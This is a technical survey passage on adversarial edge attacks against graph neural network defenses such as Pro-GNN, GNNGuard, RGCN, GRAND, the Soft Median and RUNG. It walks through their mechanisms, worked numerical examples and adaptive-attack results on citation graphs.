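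### Why the attack works on other models

The graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues built to break Pro-GNN were also unusually harmful to other defenses. For poisoning, combining them with the graphs built against RGCN gave nearly the strongest transfer attack of any pair. They were good starting points for new attacks too. Meta-PGD succeeded against the Soft Median defense and GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, only when it started from one of these graphs. Starting from a graph that had worked against a plain GCN was not enough for either defense.

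Mujkanovic and colleagues do not test why this happens, but Pro-GNN's design suggests a reason. Pro-GNN is an ordinary GCN behind several soft filters, so an edge that harms it must pass the feature and sparsity checks and still distort the averaging step that most GNNs share. Using many seeds also removes edges that work only because of quirks in one trained model. By contrast, the links to hubs that broke the low-rank filter exploited a weakness specific to that filter.

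### SG-GSR: learning from the most trustworthy links

Pro-GNN fits its new graph to the attacked one, so the false edges influence what it learns. In and colleagues tried to avoid this with SG-GSR, which first picks out a small set of links that are probably real and learns from those:

1. Score every existing link in two ways, by how similar the two nodes' features are and by how close the nodes are in the network. Keep only links that rank near the top on both.
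2. Add likely links between nodes for which the model predicts similar classes.
3. Train a GNN with attention to classify nodes and to tell the links in this set from random unlinked pairs.
4. Apply the learned attention to all the links in the attacked graph, so that suspicious ones count for less.

Step 2 is necessary because strict selection discards many real links. On Cora with 25 percent of the edges changed, In and colleagues kept the top 40 percent of links, and about 95 percent of those were real. If nearly all the attacker's changes were additions, about 70 percent of the discarded links would also have been real. The selected links also belong disproportionately to well-connected nodes. In and colleagues corrected for this by computing the link-prediction loss separately for links between two low-degree nodes, two high-degree nodes, and one of each.

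SG-GSR kept 83.1 percent accuracy on Cora under this attack, compared with 70.7 percent for Pro-GNN and 62.6 percent for SuperGAT, the attention model it builds on. SG-GSR also runs on Pubmed with the 12-gigabyte card.

The results on more realistic attacks are less impressive. In and colleagues built two graphs from Amazon reviews, linking products reviewed by the same user, and simulated fraudsters who write fake reviews.

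| Graph | Model | Clean | With fraud | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | SuperGAT | 86.0 | 81.8 | 4.2 |
| Garden | SG-GSR | 88.3 | 83.3 | 5.0 |
| Pet | SuperGAT | 87.3 | 80.6 | 6.7 |
| Pet | SG-GSR | 89.4 | 81.9 | 7.5 |

SG-GSR had the highest accuracy under fraud of all the models tested, but it lost more accuracy than SuperGAT did. Its advantage came from its higher accuracy on the clean graph.

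The structural attacks were standard Metattack and Nettack, which are not designed to get past the selection step. An adaptive attacker would add links between nodes of different classes that have similar features and lie close together. A false link that entered the trusted set could do harm both directly and by training the model to accept similar false links.

### RGDM: adding synthetic nodes

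*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds to the attacked graph without changing what is already there. Its robust graph diffusion model (RGDM) generates artificial nodes with known labels and links them to real ones. A classifier then trains on the combined graph, so a defender can use RGDM with a GCN, Pro-GNN or SG-GSR.

The generator combines an autoencoder with a diffusion model. The autoencoder compresses each node's features and links into a short vector and learns to reconstruct them. A learned mask drops links that it classifies as unreliable. A low-rank penalty applies to the vectors rather than the adjacency matrix, and it shrinks all but the largest eigenvalues, whereas Pro-GNN shrinks every singular value. The diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a new vector for the requested class. The autoencoder then turns that vector into a node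 with features and links.

The table gives accuracy on Cora with and without the added nodes. Metattack changed 25 percent of the edges before RGDM saw the graph.

| Classifier | Alone | With RGDM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 47.5 | 61.4 | 13.9 |
| Pro-GNN | 69.7 | 72.3 | 2.6 |
| SG-GSR | 77.8 | 79.1 | 1.3 |

The largest gain, for the GCN, is the least useful in practice, because the GCN with RGDM still scored slightly below the 62.1 percent that Jin and colleagues got by ignoring the edges. SG-GSR gained 1.3 points, which is less than the difference between its reported scores without RGDM, 77.8 percent in Wang and colleagues' tests and 83.1 percent in those by In and colleagues. Wang and colleagues compared both versions on the same attacked graphs, so the gain is probably real, but it doesn't establish that SG-GSR with RGDM is better than a well-tuned SG-GSR alone.

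Dilution also explains part of the effect. On Citeseer, adding 785 links reduces the share of changed edges from 25 to 20.6 percent without removing any false edges.

### How much RGDM's adaptive test gives the attacker

Wang and colleagues also ran an adaptive test in which the attacker knows the whole method and may change any edge in the finished graph, including those of the synthetic nodes. The limit on the number of changed edges is the same as in the ordinary test. In a second version, the attacker also takes gradients through the mask, replacing its hard threshold with a smooth approximation. Each entry gives the accuracy of SG-GSR alone, then with RGDM.

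| Graph | Ordinary Metattack | Attack on the finished graph | Attack through the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.8 / 79.1 | 74.8 / 77.8 | 74.5 / 76.9 |
| Citeseer | 72.7 / 75.3 | 69.5 / 73.4 | 69.2 / 72.4 |
| Political blogs | 87.8 / 88.8 | 84.7 / 87.6 | 84.4 / 86.6 |
| Pubmed | 87.2 / 88.6 | 84.9 / 87.2 | 84.6 / 86.3 |

RGDM's advantage grows when the attacker knows about it, from 1.3 to 3.0 points on Cora in the first version. This may be because the attack comes at a different point in each test. In the ordinary test, the generator learns from an attacked graph. In the adaptive test, the attacker changes edges only after the generator has produced its nodes, apparently from a clean graph. The attacker gets generous access to the synthetic nodes but can't corrupt the generator, as a real poisoning attack would. The adaptive test therefore leaves largely untested RGDM's central claim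 that its generator can learn safely from a poisoned graph.

Wang and colleagues also limited their search to the greedy Metattack at a single budget. They note that an attacker can know about the diffusion model without taking gradients through its sampling process, and they do not claim that RGDM would withstand every adaptive attack. Pro-GNN also looked robust until Mujkanovic and colleagues combined several seeds, restarts and a good starting graph.

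A stronger test would poison the graph first and then train all of RGDM on it. Computing full gradients through the autoencoder, the diffusion model and the classifier may be impractical, since training the autoencoder alone took 153 minutes on Pubmed. But the attack on Pro-GNN worked without its most computationally demanding component. A tester could start from the graphs that broke Pro-GNN, search against several simplified generators with different seeds, and run the complete defense only on the most damaging graphs.

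## Down-weighting suspicious edges and training with noise: GNNGuard, RGCN and GRAND

Pro-GNN and its successors rebuild the graph, but a defender can also leave it unchanged and limit how much a false link affects the model. GNNGuard and RGCN change the weights in the averaging step, while GRAND trains the model on randomly incomplete data. All three take much less computation to train than Pro-GNN because they don't learn a weight for every pair of nodes.

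### GNNGuard on a node with three neighbors

Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, started from the same observation as Jaccard pruning, that attackers tend to link dissimilar nodes. Jaccard pruning checks each link once, before training. GNNGuard checks every link again before each layer, using the rows of numbers that represent the two nodes at that point. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, the published code works in four steps:

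1. Compute the cosine similarity of the two nodes' rows, and drop the link if it is below 0.1.
2. Divide each remaining similarity by the node's total, so that its neighbors' values add up to one.
3. Add a self-loop with the value $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the number of links left, and apply the exponential function to every value that isn't zero.
4. Mix the result with the weights from the previous layer, in a proportion that the model learns.

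The GCN then normalizes these weights as usual. Suppose node $v$ has neighbors $a$, $b$ and $c$, with similarities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05. The last column gives the weights from the paper's formula, which differs from the code.

| | Similarity | After cut-off | Rescaled | After exponential | Paper's formula, before pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.95 | 0.47 |
| $b$ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.40 | 0.24 |
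| $c$ | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| $v$ itself | | | 0.33 | 1.40 | 0.25 |

If the similarity of $b$ falls below 0.1 in the second layer, its new weight is zero. But if the model mixes old and new weights equally, $b$ keeps half of its first-layer weight, or 0.70. Zhang and Zitnik added this memory because dropping many links at once can make training unstable.

The exponential keeps the weights surprisingly close together. Neighbor $b$ is half as similar to $v$ as $a$ is, but it gets 72 percent of $a$'s weight. Every link that passes the cut-off gets a weight between 1 and 2.72. At a well-connected node the weights are nearly equal, since ten equally similar neighbors each get 1.11 and a somewhat less similar one gets only slightly less. Most of the defense's effect therefore comes from the cut-off.

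In the first layer, the cut-off is a little harder to pass than the Jaccard filter. If two papers contain 18 vocabulary words each, sharing one word gives a similarity of 0.056 and sharing two gives 0.111, so the attacker needs pairs that share at least two. If the words were chosen at random, about 2 percent of pairs would meet this condition. That is still over 60,000 pairs in a graph of 2,485 nodes, where a 5 percent budget allows 253 changes.

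The second check is probably weaker because the GCN has by then set negative numbers to zero, which makes any two rows more alike. After this step, two unrelated rows of normally distributed numbers have an average similarity of about 0.32. The first layer has also mixed each node's row with those of its neighbors, including any false neighbor that the first check missed.

### Where the code departs from the paper

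The GNNGuard paper describes a learned pruning rule and has neither the exponential nor the fixed cut-off. The rule computes a score from a link's weights at both ends and prunes the link if the score is below 0.5. Mujkanovic and colleagues found this rule switched off in the published code, and followed the code in their own version. In GRB, a library for benchmarking defenses, learned pruning is optional.

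Pruning accounted for much of GNNGuard's improvement in the original results. On a reduced version of the arXiv graph, a GCN under attack classified 23.5 percent of the targets correctly. GNNGuard raised this to 42.5 percent, but only to 35.0 percent without pruning. Removing the memory had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy to 40.5 percent. It is unclear whether these figures come from the learned pruning rule or the fixed cut-off.

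Zhang and Zitnik also say that GNNGuard's computation grows only with the number of links, but the GRB version computes the similarity of every pair of nodes before selecting the linked pairs. On a large graph, this removes GNNGuard's efficiency advantage over methods such as Pro-GNN.

### The original evidence for GNNGuard

Zhang and Zitnik tested GNNGuard on poisoned graphs. The table below gives accuracy on Cora. In the first row, Nettack could make as many changes to a target node's links as the node had links. In the second, it could change only the links of the target's neighbors. Metattack changed 20 percent of all edges.

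| Attack | GCN | Jaccard | Low-rank SVD | RGCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack, target's links | 25.0 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 21.5 | 70.5 |
| Nettack, neighbors' links | 41.0 | 52.0 | 42.5 | 60.5 | 66.5 |
| Metattack | 57.8 | 68.4 | 67.8 | 57.1 | 71.4 |

GNNGuard did best in every row, and it lowered the GCN's clean accuracy by less than one point. With Metattack at 25 percent, it kept 72.9 percent accuracy, compared with 53.1 percent for the GCN. That is higher than the 71.4 percent it kept at the smaller budget, so the larger attack can't have been the strongest possible.

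The paper also says that GNNGuard restores accuracy under Nettack to roughly its level without an attack. This comparison is misleading because the clean figure of 82.6 percent covers the whole test set, while the 40 targets were all nodes that the model had classified correctly before the attack. Accuracy on the targets therefore started at 100 percent, and GNNGuard's 70.5 percent under attack means that the attack still succeeded on nearly three in ten. The mismatch also explains why some GNNGuard models appear more accurate under attack than on the clean graph.

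These attacks weren't designed to get past the similarity check. *GNNGuard* appeared at NeurIPS in 2020, and the first reviewer on its conference page named the lack of an adaptive attack as a main weakness. The reviewer was inclined to raise the paper's score if the defense survived one.

### Two repairs to the gradient

Mujkanovic and colleagues needed two changes to attack GNNGuard with gradients. They first moved the hard cut-off, because its position in the published code blocks the gradient for links below the threshold. Moving it gave the attack a gradient for those links too, which it could use to estimate how useful they would be.

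They also raised a small stabilizing constant from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$. The rescaling step divides by the total similarity of a node's neighbors, and the code replaces that total with 1 if it is smaller than the constant. On a real graph with whole edges, the cut-off ensures that any total above zero is at least 0.1. During a PGD search, however, edges are fractional and the total can be tiny. With the original constant, dividing by it can multiply the gradient by up to a million, so a few nodes with almost no remaining links could dominate the search. The new constant limits this factor to a hundred.

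As expected, the resulting attacks mostly added links between nodes with very similar features. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the node pairs changed by these attacks belonged to the same class more often than in attacks on a plain GCN, which suggests that GNNGuard blocked some of the most harmful links between classes. But the changes still available to the attacker were damaging enough, and they do not name GNNGuard among the defenses that kept some robustness.

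### RGCN: a mean and a variance for every node

RGCN, from 2019, doesn't compare neighbors with each other. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each number in a node's hidden row with a normal distribution, which has a mean $m$ and a variance $s$. The variance is supposed to measure how uncertain the model is about that number. They expected attacks to raise it, because false links are unusual, and designed the averaging step to give uncertain values less weight:

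$$m_i' = \sum_j \frac{w_j\, m_j}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}}, \qquad s_i' = \sum_j \frac{w_j^2\, s_j}{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}, \qquad w_j = e^{-\gamma s_j}.$$

The sums run over node $i$ and its neighbors, and $\tilde{d}$ is again the number of neighbors plus one. The model then applies separate learned weights to the means and the variances. With $\gamma = 1$, the value Zhu and colleagues used, variances of 0, 1 and 3 give weights of 1, 0.37 and 0.05. Each dimension has its own weight, so the model can down-weight part of a neighbor's row and still use the rest.

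At the last layer, the model draws a random score from each distribution:

$$z = m + r\sqrt{s},$$

where $r$ comes from a standard normal distribution. It turns these scores into class probabilities. The randomness makes large variances costly during training, so the easiest solution would be to shrink them all to zero. Every weight would then be 1, and the model would behave like an ordinary GCN. A regularizer works against this by penalizing the distance between the first layer's distributions and a standard normal distribution. For one dimension, the penalty is

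$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s + m^2 - 1 - \ln s\right),$$

which is smallest at a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

### Whether a false link raises the variance

Zhu and colleagues checked their central assumption by attacking nodes with Nettack and plotting the average variance of those nodes in the first layer. On all three citation graphs, the variance rose with the number of changes, but only slightly. The plot's axis runs from 0.14 to 0.26. These variances correspond to weights of 0.87 and 0.77, so even a rise across the full range would reduce a node's influence by only about 11 percent.

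The first layer also computes its variances only from each node's own features, not its links. A false link can therefore change them only by changing the weights the model learns when it is retrained on the poisoned graph. In an evasion attack the weights stay fixed, so false links don't change these variances.

Later variances do depend on the links, but a false link can lower them. Take a node with three neighbors, each of which also has three links, and suppose that $w_j^2 s_j = 1$ for every node. The averaged variance is $4 \times 1/16 = 0.25$. Now add a false neighbor that had three links before:

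$$s' = \frac{1}{25} + \frac{3}{20} + \frac{1}{25} = 0.23.$$

The variance falls because the formula treats each neighbor as an independent measurement, and averaging more measurements reduces noise. If the false neighbor had only one link before, the result rises 3 percent, to 0.257.

The formula also doesn't account for disagreement between neighbors' means. If two neighbors have means of $+1$ and $-1$, the averaged variance is the same as if both had means of $+1$. An attacker can therefore choose false neighbors from another class that have low variances, and RGCN will give them nearly full weight.

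### RGCN's results and the attack on it

RGCN was about as accurate as existing models on clean graphs. On Cora it reached 82.8 percent, compared with 81.5 percent for the GCN and 83.0 percent for GAT, which uses learned attention. Zhu and colleagues then added random false links, up to as many as there were real ones, and separately tested two attacks that target single nodes. RGCN stayed ahead of both other models throughout. However, the targeted nodes all had more than ten links, and no global attack was publicly available at the time.

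Later tests with standard attacks were less favorable to RGCN. In Zhang and Zitnik's experiments on Cora, it did slightly worse than an undefended GCN under Metattack and when Nettack changed the target's own links. It helped on Cora only when Nettack had to attack through the target's neighbors, classifying 60.5 percent of the targets correctly, compared with 41.0 percent for the GCN. On their three other graphs, RGCN beat the GCN when Nettack changed the target's own links, but only by one to ten percentage points.

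Mujkanovic and colleagues found that a direct gradient attack on the complete RGCN model was already strong. They needed to change the model only for poisoning attacks that followed the gradient through training. In the sampling step, the code adds a constant of $10^{-8}$ to the variance before taking the square root, so the slope of the square root is 5,000 when the variance is zero. Raising the constant to $10^{-2}$ reduces this slope to 5, which kept the gradient calculation stable. They do not list RGCN or GNNGuard among the defenses that retained some robustness.

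### GRAND: hiding half the nodes during training

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Random Neural Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs*, designed GRAND mainly for graphs with few labels. A model that sees only 20 labeled papers per field can easily memorize them, so GRAND also learns from the unlabeled ones. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Choose nodes at random, each with a probability of one half, and set all their features to zero. Double the features of the others to keep the expected values the same.
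2. Spread the features over the graph several times and average the results.
3. Classify each node from its averaged features with a small network that doesn't use the links again.
4. Repeat the first three steps to get several predictions per node, and penalize differences between them.

Feng and colleagues call the first step DropNode. With $\tilde{X}$ for the features that remain, the second step computes

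$$\bar{X} = \frac{1}{K+1} \sum_{k=0}^{K} \hat{A}^k \tilde{X}.$$

The $k=0$ term contains a node's own features, the $k=1$ term adds its neighbors' features, and the $k=2$ term adds the features of their neighbors. Feng and colleagues used $K=8$ on Cora and $K=2$ on Citeseer.

The penalty in the fourth step is the consistency loss. Suppose two rounds of dropping give a paper probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 for "theory", with one other class. Their average is 0.7. GRAND makes this average more decisive by raising the probabilities to a power and rescaling them. With a power of 2, the probability of "theory" becomes

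$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.84.$$

The loss is the mean squared distance of the two predictions from this target. It pushes both predictions up, and it pushes the second one more. The loss doesn't use labels, so every paper in the graph contributes to it.

GRAND worked well for its main purpose. With the standard 20 labels per field, it reached 85.4 percent accuracy on Cora, compared with 81.5 percent for the GCN. The gap grew when only 1 percent of the nodes had labels, with GRAND at 69.1 percent and the GCN at 62.8 percent.

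The evidence for robustness took up much less of the paper. When Feng and colleagues added 10 percent random links to Cora, GRAND's accuracy fell by 7 percent, while the GCN's fell by 12 percent and GAT's by 37 percent. Results on random links reveal little about how a model would handle an attacker who chooses the links. Under Metattack, GRAND's lead over the GCN grew with the size of the attack. But because GRAND was sensitive to $K$, Feng and colleagues searched for the best value again at each attack size, while keeping the GCN's settings fixed. A real defender couldn't tune this way, because they wouldn't know the size of the attack.

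### Holding the randomness still

GRAND drops features only during training. It predicts from the full features and gives the same answer every time, so its randomness doesn't hinder an evasion attack. Poisoning is harder because the attacker has to work out how changing an edge affects a training run that drops the features of a different random half of the nodes in every round.

To attack GRAND, Mujkanovic and colleagues used the same random seed in every step of Metattack and Meta-PGD. Otherwise, the measured effect of an edge changed between steps because different nodes were dropped, and the search made no steady progress. Against Pro-GNN, they instead used many seeds to find edges that did damage in every version of the model. A tester who fixes the seed should still train the final model with other seeds, to check that the attack doesn't work only for one particular sequence of dropped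 nodes.

To save memory, they also cut the number of predictions per training round to one and wrote their own gradient calculation for the spreading step. Even then, Meta-PGD worked only when it started from the borrowed Pro-GNN graph. Without that graph, a tester could easily have concluded that GRAND resists poisoning.

### Why deleting links helps against GNNGuard and GRAND

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that attacks on every model they studied mostly added edges, but that deleting edges was disproportionately useful against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft Median.

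For GNNGuard the reason is fairly clear. Its similarity check can weaken a suspicious added link, but it can't restore a deleted one. The rescaling step then makes a deletion more harmful. Suppose, in the earlier example, that $a$ has the same class as $v$ and $b$ has a different one. Before the final normalization, $b$ has 29 percent of the total weight at $v$. If the attacker deletes the link to $a$, the rescaled value of $b$ rises to 1 and its share of the weight rises to 62 percent. In a plain average of $v$, $a$ and $b$, the same deletion would raise that share only from 33 to 50 percent.

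It is more surprising that deletions help against GRAND, since GRAND trains with half the nodes' features missing. This is probably because DropNode hides features but leaves the links in place. When it hides a neighbor's features, information from the nodes behind that neighbor still reaches the target. Deleting the link cuts off the neighbor and everything that reached the target only through it, which training never simulates. GRAND also has no filter against dissimilar neighbors, and attacks on it added links between nodes at least as dissimilar as those linked in attacks on a plain GCN.

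Of GNNGuard, RGCN and GRAND, only GRAND kept some of its robustness, mainly on Citeseer and less on Cora ML, and its gains were smaller than the original results suggested. Part of its advantage may come from the $k=0$ term, which contains only the node's own features, so edge changes can't affect it. With $K=2$, this term makes up a third of the average. A tester could check this explanation by giving an undefended GCN the same fixed share of each node's own features and attacking both models again.

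## Replacing the average with a robust estimator

GNNGuard and RGCN try to recognize false neighbors and give them less weight. A defender can also replace the average with an estimate that a minority of false neighbors can't move very far, whatever those neighbors look like. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) builds a GNN this way. It treats a false link as one more value in a sample, so the defense becomes the old statistical problem of finding the center of data that contain outliers.

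### Breakdown points

Suppose a node's true neighbors have the values 1, 1.1, 0.9 and 1, and an attacker adds a false neighbor with the value 10. The average rises from 1 to 2.8, while the median stays at 1. If the false value is 1,000, the average is 200.8 and the median is still 1.

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of values an attacker must corrupt to move the result as far as they like. Corrupting a single value is enough for an average, so its breakdown point approaches zero as the sample grows. The median has a breakdown point of one half, the highest possible.

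A median fails once the false values are in the majority. If a node has two true neighbors, with values 1 and 1.1, and three false ones with the value 10, the median is 10 and the average is 6.42, so the median is further from the true values.

An attacker can easily create such a majority in a sparse graph. A node with $d$ links combines $d+1$ true values, including its own. Adding a false link or deleting a true one reduces the margin of true values over false ones by one, so $d+1$ changes produce a tie. For a paper with one or two links, that is only two or three changes, and citation graphs contain many such papers.

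This count also suggests why the deletions reported in the previous section were unusually useful against the Soft Median defense. One extreme false neighbor can outweigh several true ones in an average, which favors additions. But a median counts each neighbor about equally, so deleting a true one helps the attacker about as much as adding a false one.

An attacker may not need a majority, because the breakdown point describes unlimited errors, while a classifier makes a mistake as soon as the result crosses the boundary between two classes. Suppose the true neighbors have the values −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and a positive result means the correct class. Their median is 0.2. Adding two false neighbors with the value −5 moves the median to −0.05, which changes the class although only a third of the values are false.

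### The Soft Medoid and the Soft Median

A node's hidden row contains many numbers, and training needs a gradient, so an ordinary median doesn't fit well into a GNN. Geisler and colleagues tried a differentiable version of the median for each dimension, but it took too much computation. They chose the medoid instead, which is the data point with the smallest total distance to all the others, and smoothed it into a weighted average:

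$$t_{\text{medoid}} = \sum_i s_i x_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \lVert x_j - x_i \rVert\right)}{\sum_q \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \lVert x_j - x_q \rVert\right)}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the row of neighbor $i$. This estimator, the Soft Medoid, gives a large weight to a neighbor close to the others and almost none to a remote one.

In 2021, Geisler and colleagues replaced it with the Soft Median, which needs fewer distances. It finds the median $\bar{x}$ of each dimension separately and weights each neighbor by its distance from that point:

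$$t_{\text{median}} = \sum_i s_i x_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert \bar{x} - x_i \rVert / (T\sqrt{h})\right)}{\sum_q \exp\left(-\lVert \bar{x} - x_q \rVert / (T\sqrt{h})\right)},$$

where $h$ is the length of a row. In a GNN, both methods also multiply $s_i$ by the usual edge weight and rescale the result to keep the total weight unchanged.

The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the weights fall with distance. As $T$ approaches zero, the Soft Medoid becomes the exact medoid, and the Soft Median becomes the neighbor closest to $\bar{x}$. As $T$ grows without limit, both become the ordinary average. The table shows both estimators applied to the neighbors 1, 1.1, 0.9, 1 and 10.

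| Temperature | Soft Medoid | Soft Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 1.83 |
| 50 | 2.15 | 2.56 |
| No limit (average) | 2.80 | 2.80 |

The same temperature means different things in the two columns, because the Soft Medoid adds up the distances to all the neighbors.

The weight of a false neighbor shrinks faster than its value grows, so both methods have a breakdown point of one half at every finite temperature, even at 50, where they are not far from an average. With the Soft Median at a temperature of 10, moving the false neighbor from 10 to 100 brings the result back from 1.83 to 1.00. The most harmful false neighbor is therefore at a moderate distance, where the breakdown point doesn't limit how much harm it does.

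Lower temperatures reduce accuracy on the clean graph. On Cora ML, the Soft Medoid's accuracy was 82.3 percent at a temperature of 1, 79.5 percent at 0.5 and 77.0 percent at 0.2. Geisler and colleagues found that robustness peaked at around 0.2, and suggested that at lower temperatures the model uses only one of its inputs.

### Finding more neighbors with PageRank

To give the estimator more values, both defenses first replace the adjacency matrix with personalized PageRank scores. Imagine a walker who starts at node $v$ and follows random links, but before each step stops with probability $\alpha$. The score of another node is roughly the probability that the walk ends there. In matrix form,

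$$\Pi = \alpha \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-\alpha)^k \hat{A}^k = \alpha\left(I - (1-\alpha)\hat{A}\right)^{-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.15$, the usual setting, a node's own row gets a weight of at least 0.15, no matter how many false links the node has. The defense keeps only the 64 highest scores for each node. A paper with two citations can then draw on dozens of papers. The Soft Median combined with this step is called Soft-Median-GDC, after graph diffusion convolution, the general name for such preprocessing.

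More values do not necessarily mean a smaller share for the attacker, because false neighbors bring their own neighbors with them. Consider a paper with two true links and three false ones. Counting the paper itself, half the values in a plain neighborhood are false. Now suppose that a walker who crosses a false link never returns. The share $f$ of walks that end on the false side satisfies

$$f = 0.85\left(\frac{3}{6} + \frac{f}{6}\right),$$

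which gives 49.5 percent. By this rough calculation, PageRank hardly changes the balance. Its benefit is more likely that a median of many true values is steadier than a median of two or three, so it takes a larger share of false ones to push it across a class boundary.

The 2020 experiments suggest that the Soft Medoid and PageRank each need the other, but they don't establish how much a properly tuned Soft Medoid would achieve alone. Geisler and colleagues scored each model by adding up, over many budgets, the share of nodes whose correct predictions they could guarantee against attack. A GCN scored 1.84, a GCN with PageRank 1.98, the Soft Medoid without PageRank 1.86, and the Soft Medoid with PageRank 5.60. However, the Soft Medoid without PageRank ran at a temperature of 50, where it is close to an average, while the combination ran at 0.2.

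### Cost on large graphs

The Soft Medoid needs the distance between every pair of neighbors. For a node with 64 neighbors, that is 2,016 distances, while the Soft Median needs 64. On Cora ML, one round of training took 211 milliseconds for the Soft Medoid with PageRank and 7 milliseconds for a GCN with PageRank.

Even with the Soft Median, Geisler and colleagues had to shrink their network to run it on Products, a graph of 2.4 million items sold by Amazon, with a 32-gigabyte GPU. The smaller network's clean accuracy was 65.6 percent, compared with 75.1 percent for the GCN. Accuracy rose to 74.9 percent when they put the Soft Median into PPRGo, a GNN that combines neighbors only once, using PageRank weights. This version also ran on a citation graph of 111 million papers, using less than 11 gigabytes of memory.

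### The designers' own adaptive attacks

Geisler and colleagues were among the few designers of graph defenses who attacked their own defense directly. They used PR-BCD, the block-based attack described earlier, and a greedy version of it that rarely reverses a change. The table gives accuracy on Cora ML after the stronger of the two attacks. Before the attack, all three models were between 82 and 85 percent accurate.

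| Edges changed | GCN | GCN with PageRank | Soft Median with PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69.9 | 71.1 | 73.5 |
| 10% | 61.9 | 64.5 | 69.0 |
| 25% | 47.5 | 53.2 | 61.5 |
| 50% | 30.9 | 45.7 | 56.4 |
| 100% | 14.1 | 39.6 | 52.3 |

The Soft Median keeps an advantage under direct attacks, but a much smaller one than under transfer attacks. With 10 percent of the edges changed, it led a plain GCN by 13 points under attacks computed on the GCN and by 7 points under direct attacks. With 1 percent of the edges changed, the three models performed almost the same.

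The choice of attack also mattered more for the defended model. With a 10 percent budget, the greedy attack was slightly stronger than PR-BCD on the GCN, but it left the Soft Median with 74.9 percent accuracy, almost six points more than PR-BCD did. A tester who used only the attack that was stronger on the GCN would have overrated the defense.

An MLP reaches about 60 percent accuracy on this graph. The GCN falls below that at a budget of a little over 10 percent, and the Soft Median at roughly 30 percent. EvA, the gradient-free search, later pushed the Soft Median below the MLP with a budget of about 20 percent, though it counts the budget differently.

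These global attacks covered only small graphs because differentiating the PageRank step meant inverting a matrix with a row for every node, which becomes impractical as the graph grows. Geisler and colleagues used transfer attacks for their global results on larger graphs. For single nodes, they found a faster method that updates the scores of one node at a time, so they could attack PPRGo directly even on the largest graph. The table gives the percentage of targets whose prediction PR-BCD changed, with a budget equal to the target's degree.

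| Graph | GCN | PPRGo | PPRGo with Soft Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 95.8 | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| Citeseer | 85.0 | 60.0 | 51.7 |
| Products | 99.2 | 95.0 | 25.0 |
| 111 million papers | – | 97.5 | 30.0 |

The last row rests on a single run with 40 targets, so it is imprecise, but the gap is far too large for chance.

### Giving every candidate edge a gradient

Mujkanovic and colleagues lowered these estimates further. The Soft Median computes distances only for the nodes that a target already uses, and the PageRank step keeps only 64 of those. A node outside this group has no weight, so the gradient used in an attack doesn't measure the effect of linking to it.

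The adaptive attack removed the cut to 64 nodes during the search and measured the distance from each target's median to every node in the graph. This changes the model's internal values, but it gives every candidate edge a gradient. The final test again used the complete defense. PGD also needed a good starting point. For evasion, it was enough to start from a perturbed graph that had worked against a GCN.

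The edges that worked best against the Soft Median joined nodes of the same class more often than the edges in attacks on a GCN did, which suggests that the defense blocked some of the most harmful links. In attacks on single nodes, they also tended to join nodes with similar features, though less so than in attacks on GNNGuard. This matches the arithmetic above, where a moderately distant false neighbor does more harm than an extreme one. The tendency to join similar nodes disappeared in global attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest that this is because an attacker who can change many edges also changes which values count as outliers.

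Of the seven defenses, only Soft-Median-GDC and GRAND kept an advantage over a tuned GCN, and only in some settings. Soft-Median-GDC's result for single nodes may still be too favorable, because Mujkanovic and colleagues did not run the greedy brute-force attack on it, which was usually the strongest attack on other defenses. They left it out because it would have had to recompute the PageRank scores for every candidate edge.

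### RUNG: ignoring distant neighbors completely

*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) investigated why even the Soft Median fails under large attacks. The study first ran adaptive evasion attacks on single nodes in Cora ML and Citeseer. The Soft Median and two other models, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, clearly beat the GCN by similar amounts, but all three fell below the MLP as the attack budget grew.

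The three models solve nearly the same problem. An average is the value with the smallest sum of squared differences from the data, and a median is the value with the smallest sum of absolute differences. A GCN in effect penalizes squared differences between linked nodes, while these three penalize absolute ones. A neighbor's pull grows with its distance under a squared penalty but is the same at any distance under an absolute one. A distant false neighbor therefore can't dominate, but its pull doesn't weaken with distance either, and the effects of many false neighbors add up, which Hou and colleagues call the estimation bias.

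Their model, RUNG, uses a penalty that levels off. For two linked nodes whose rows differ by $y$, it is

$$\rho_\gamma(y) = \begin{cases} y - \dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y < \gamma, \\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y \ge \gamma. \end{cases}$$

A neighbor's pull is the slope of its penalty. Beyond the threshold $\gamma$ the penalty is constant, so the neighbor has no pull. The table compares the pulls of the different penalties for $\gamma = 3$.

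| Difference | Squared | Absolute | RUNG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 18 | 1 | 0 |

RUNG looks for node values $f_i$ that minimize

$$\sum_{(i,j)} \rho_\gamma\left(\left\lVert \frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}} \right\rVert\right) + \lambda \sum_i \lVert f_i - f_i^{(0)} \rVert^2,$$

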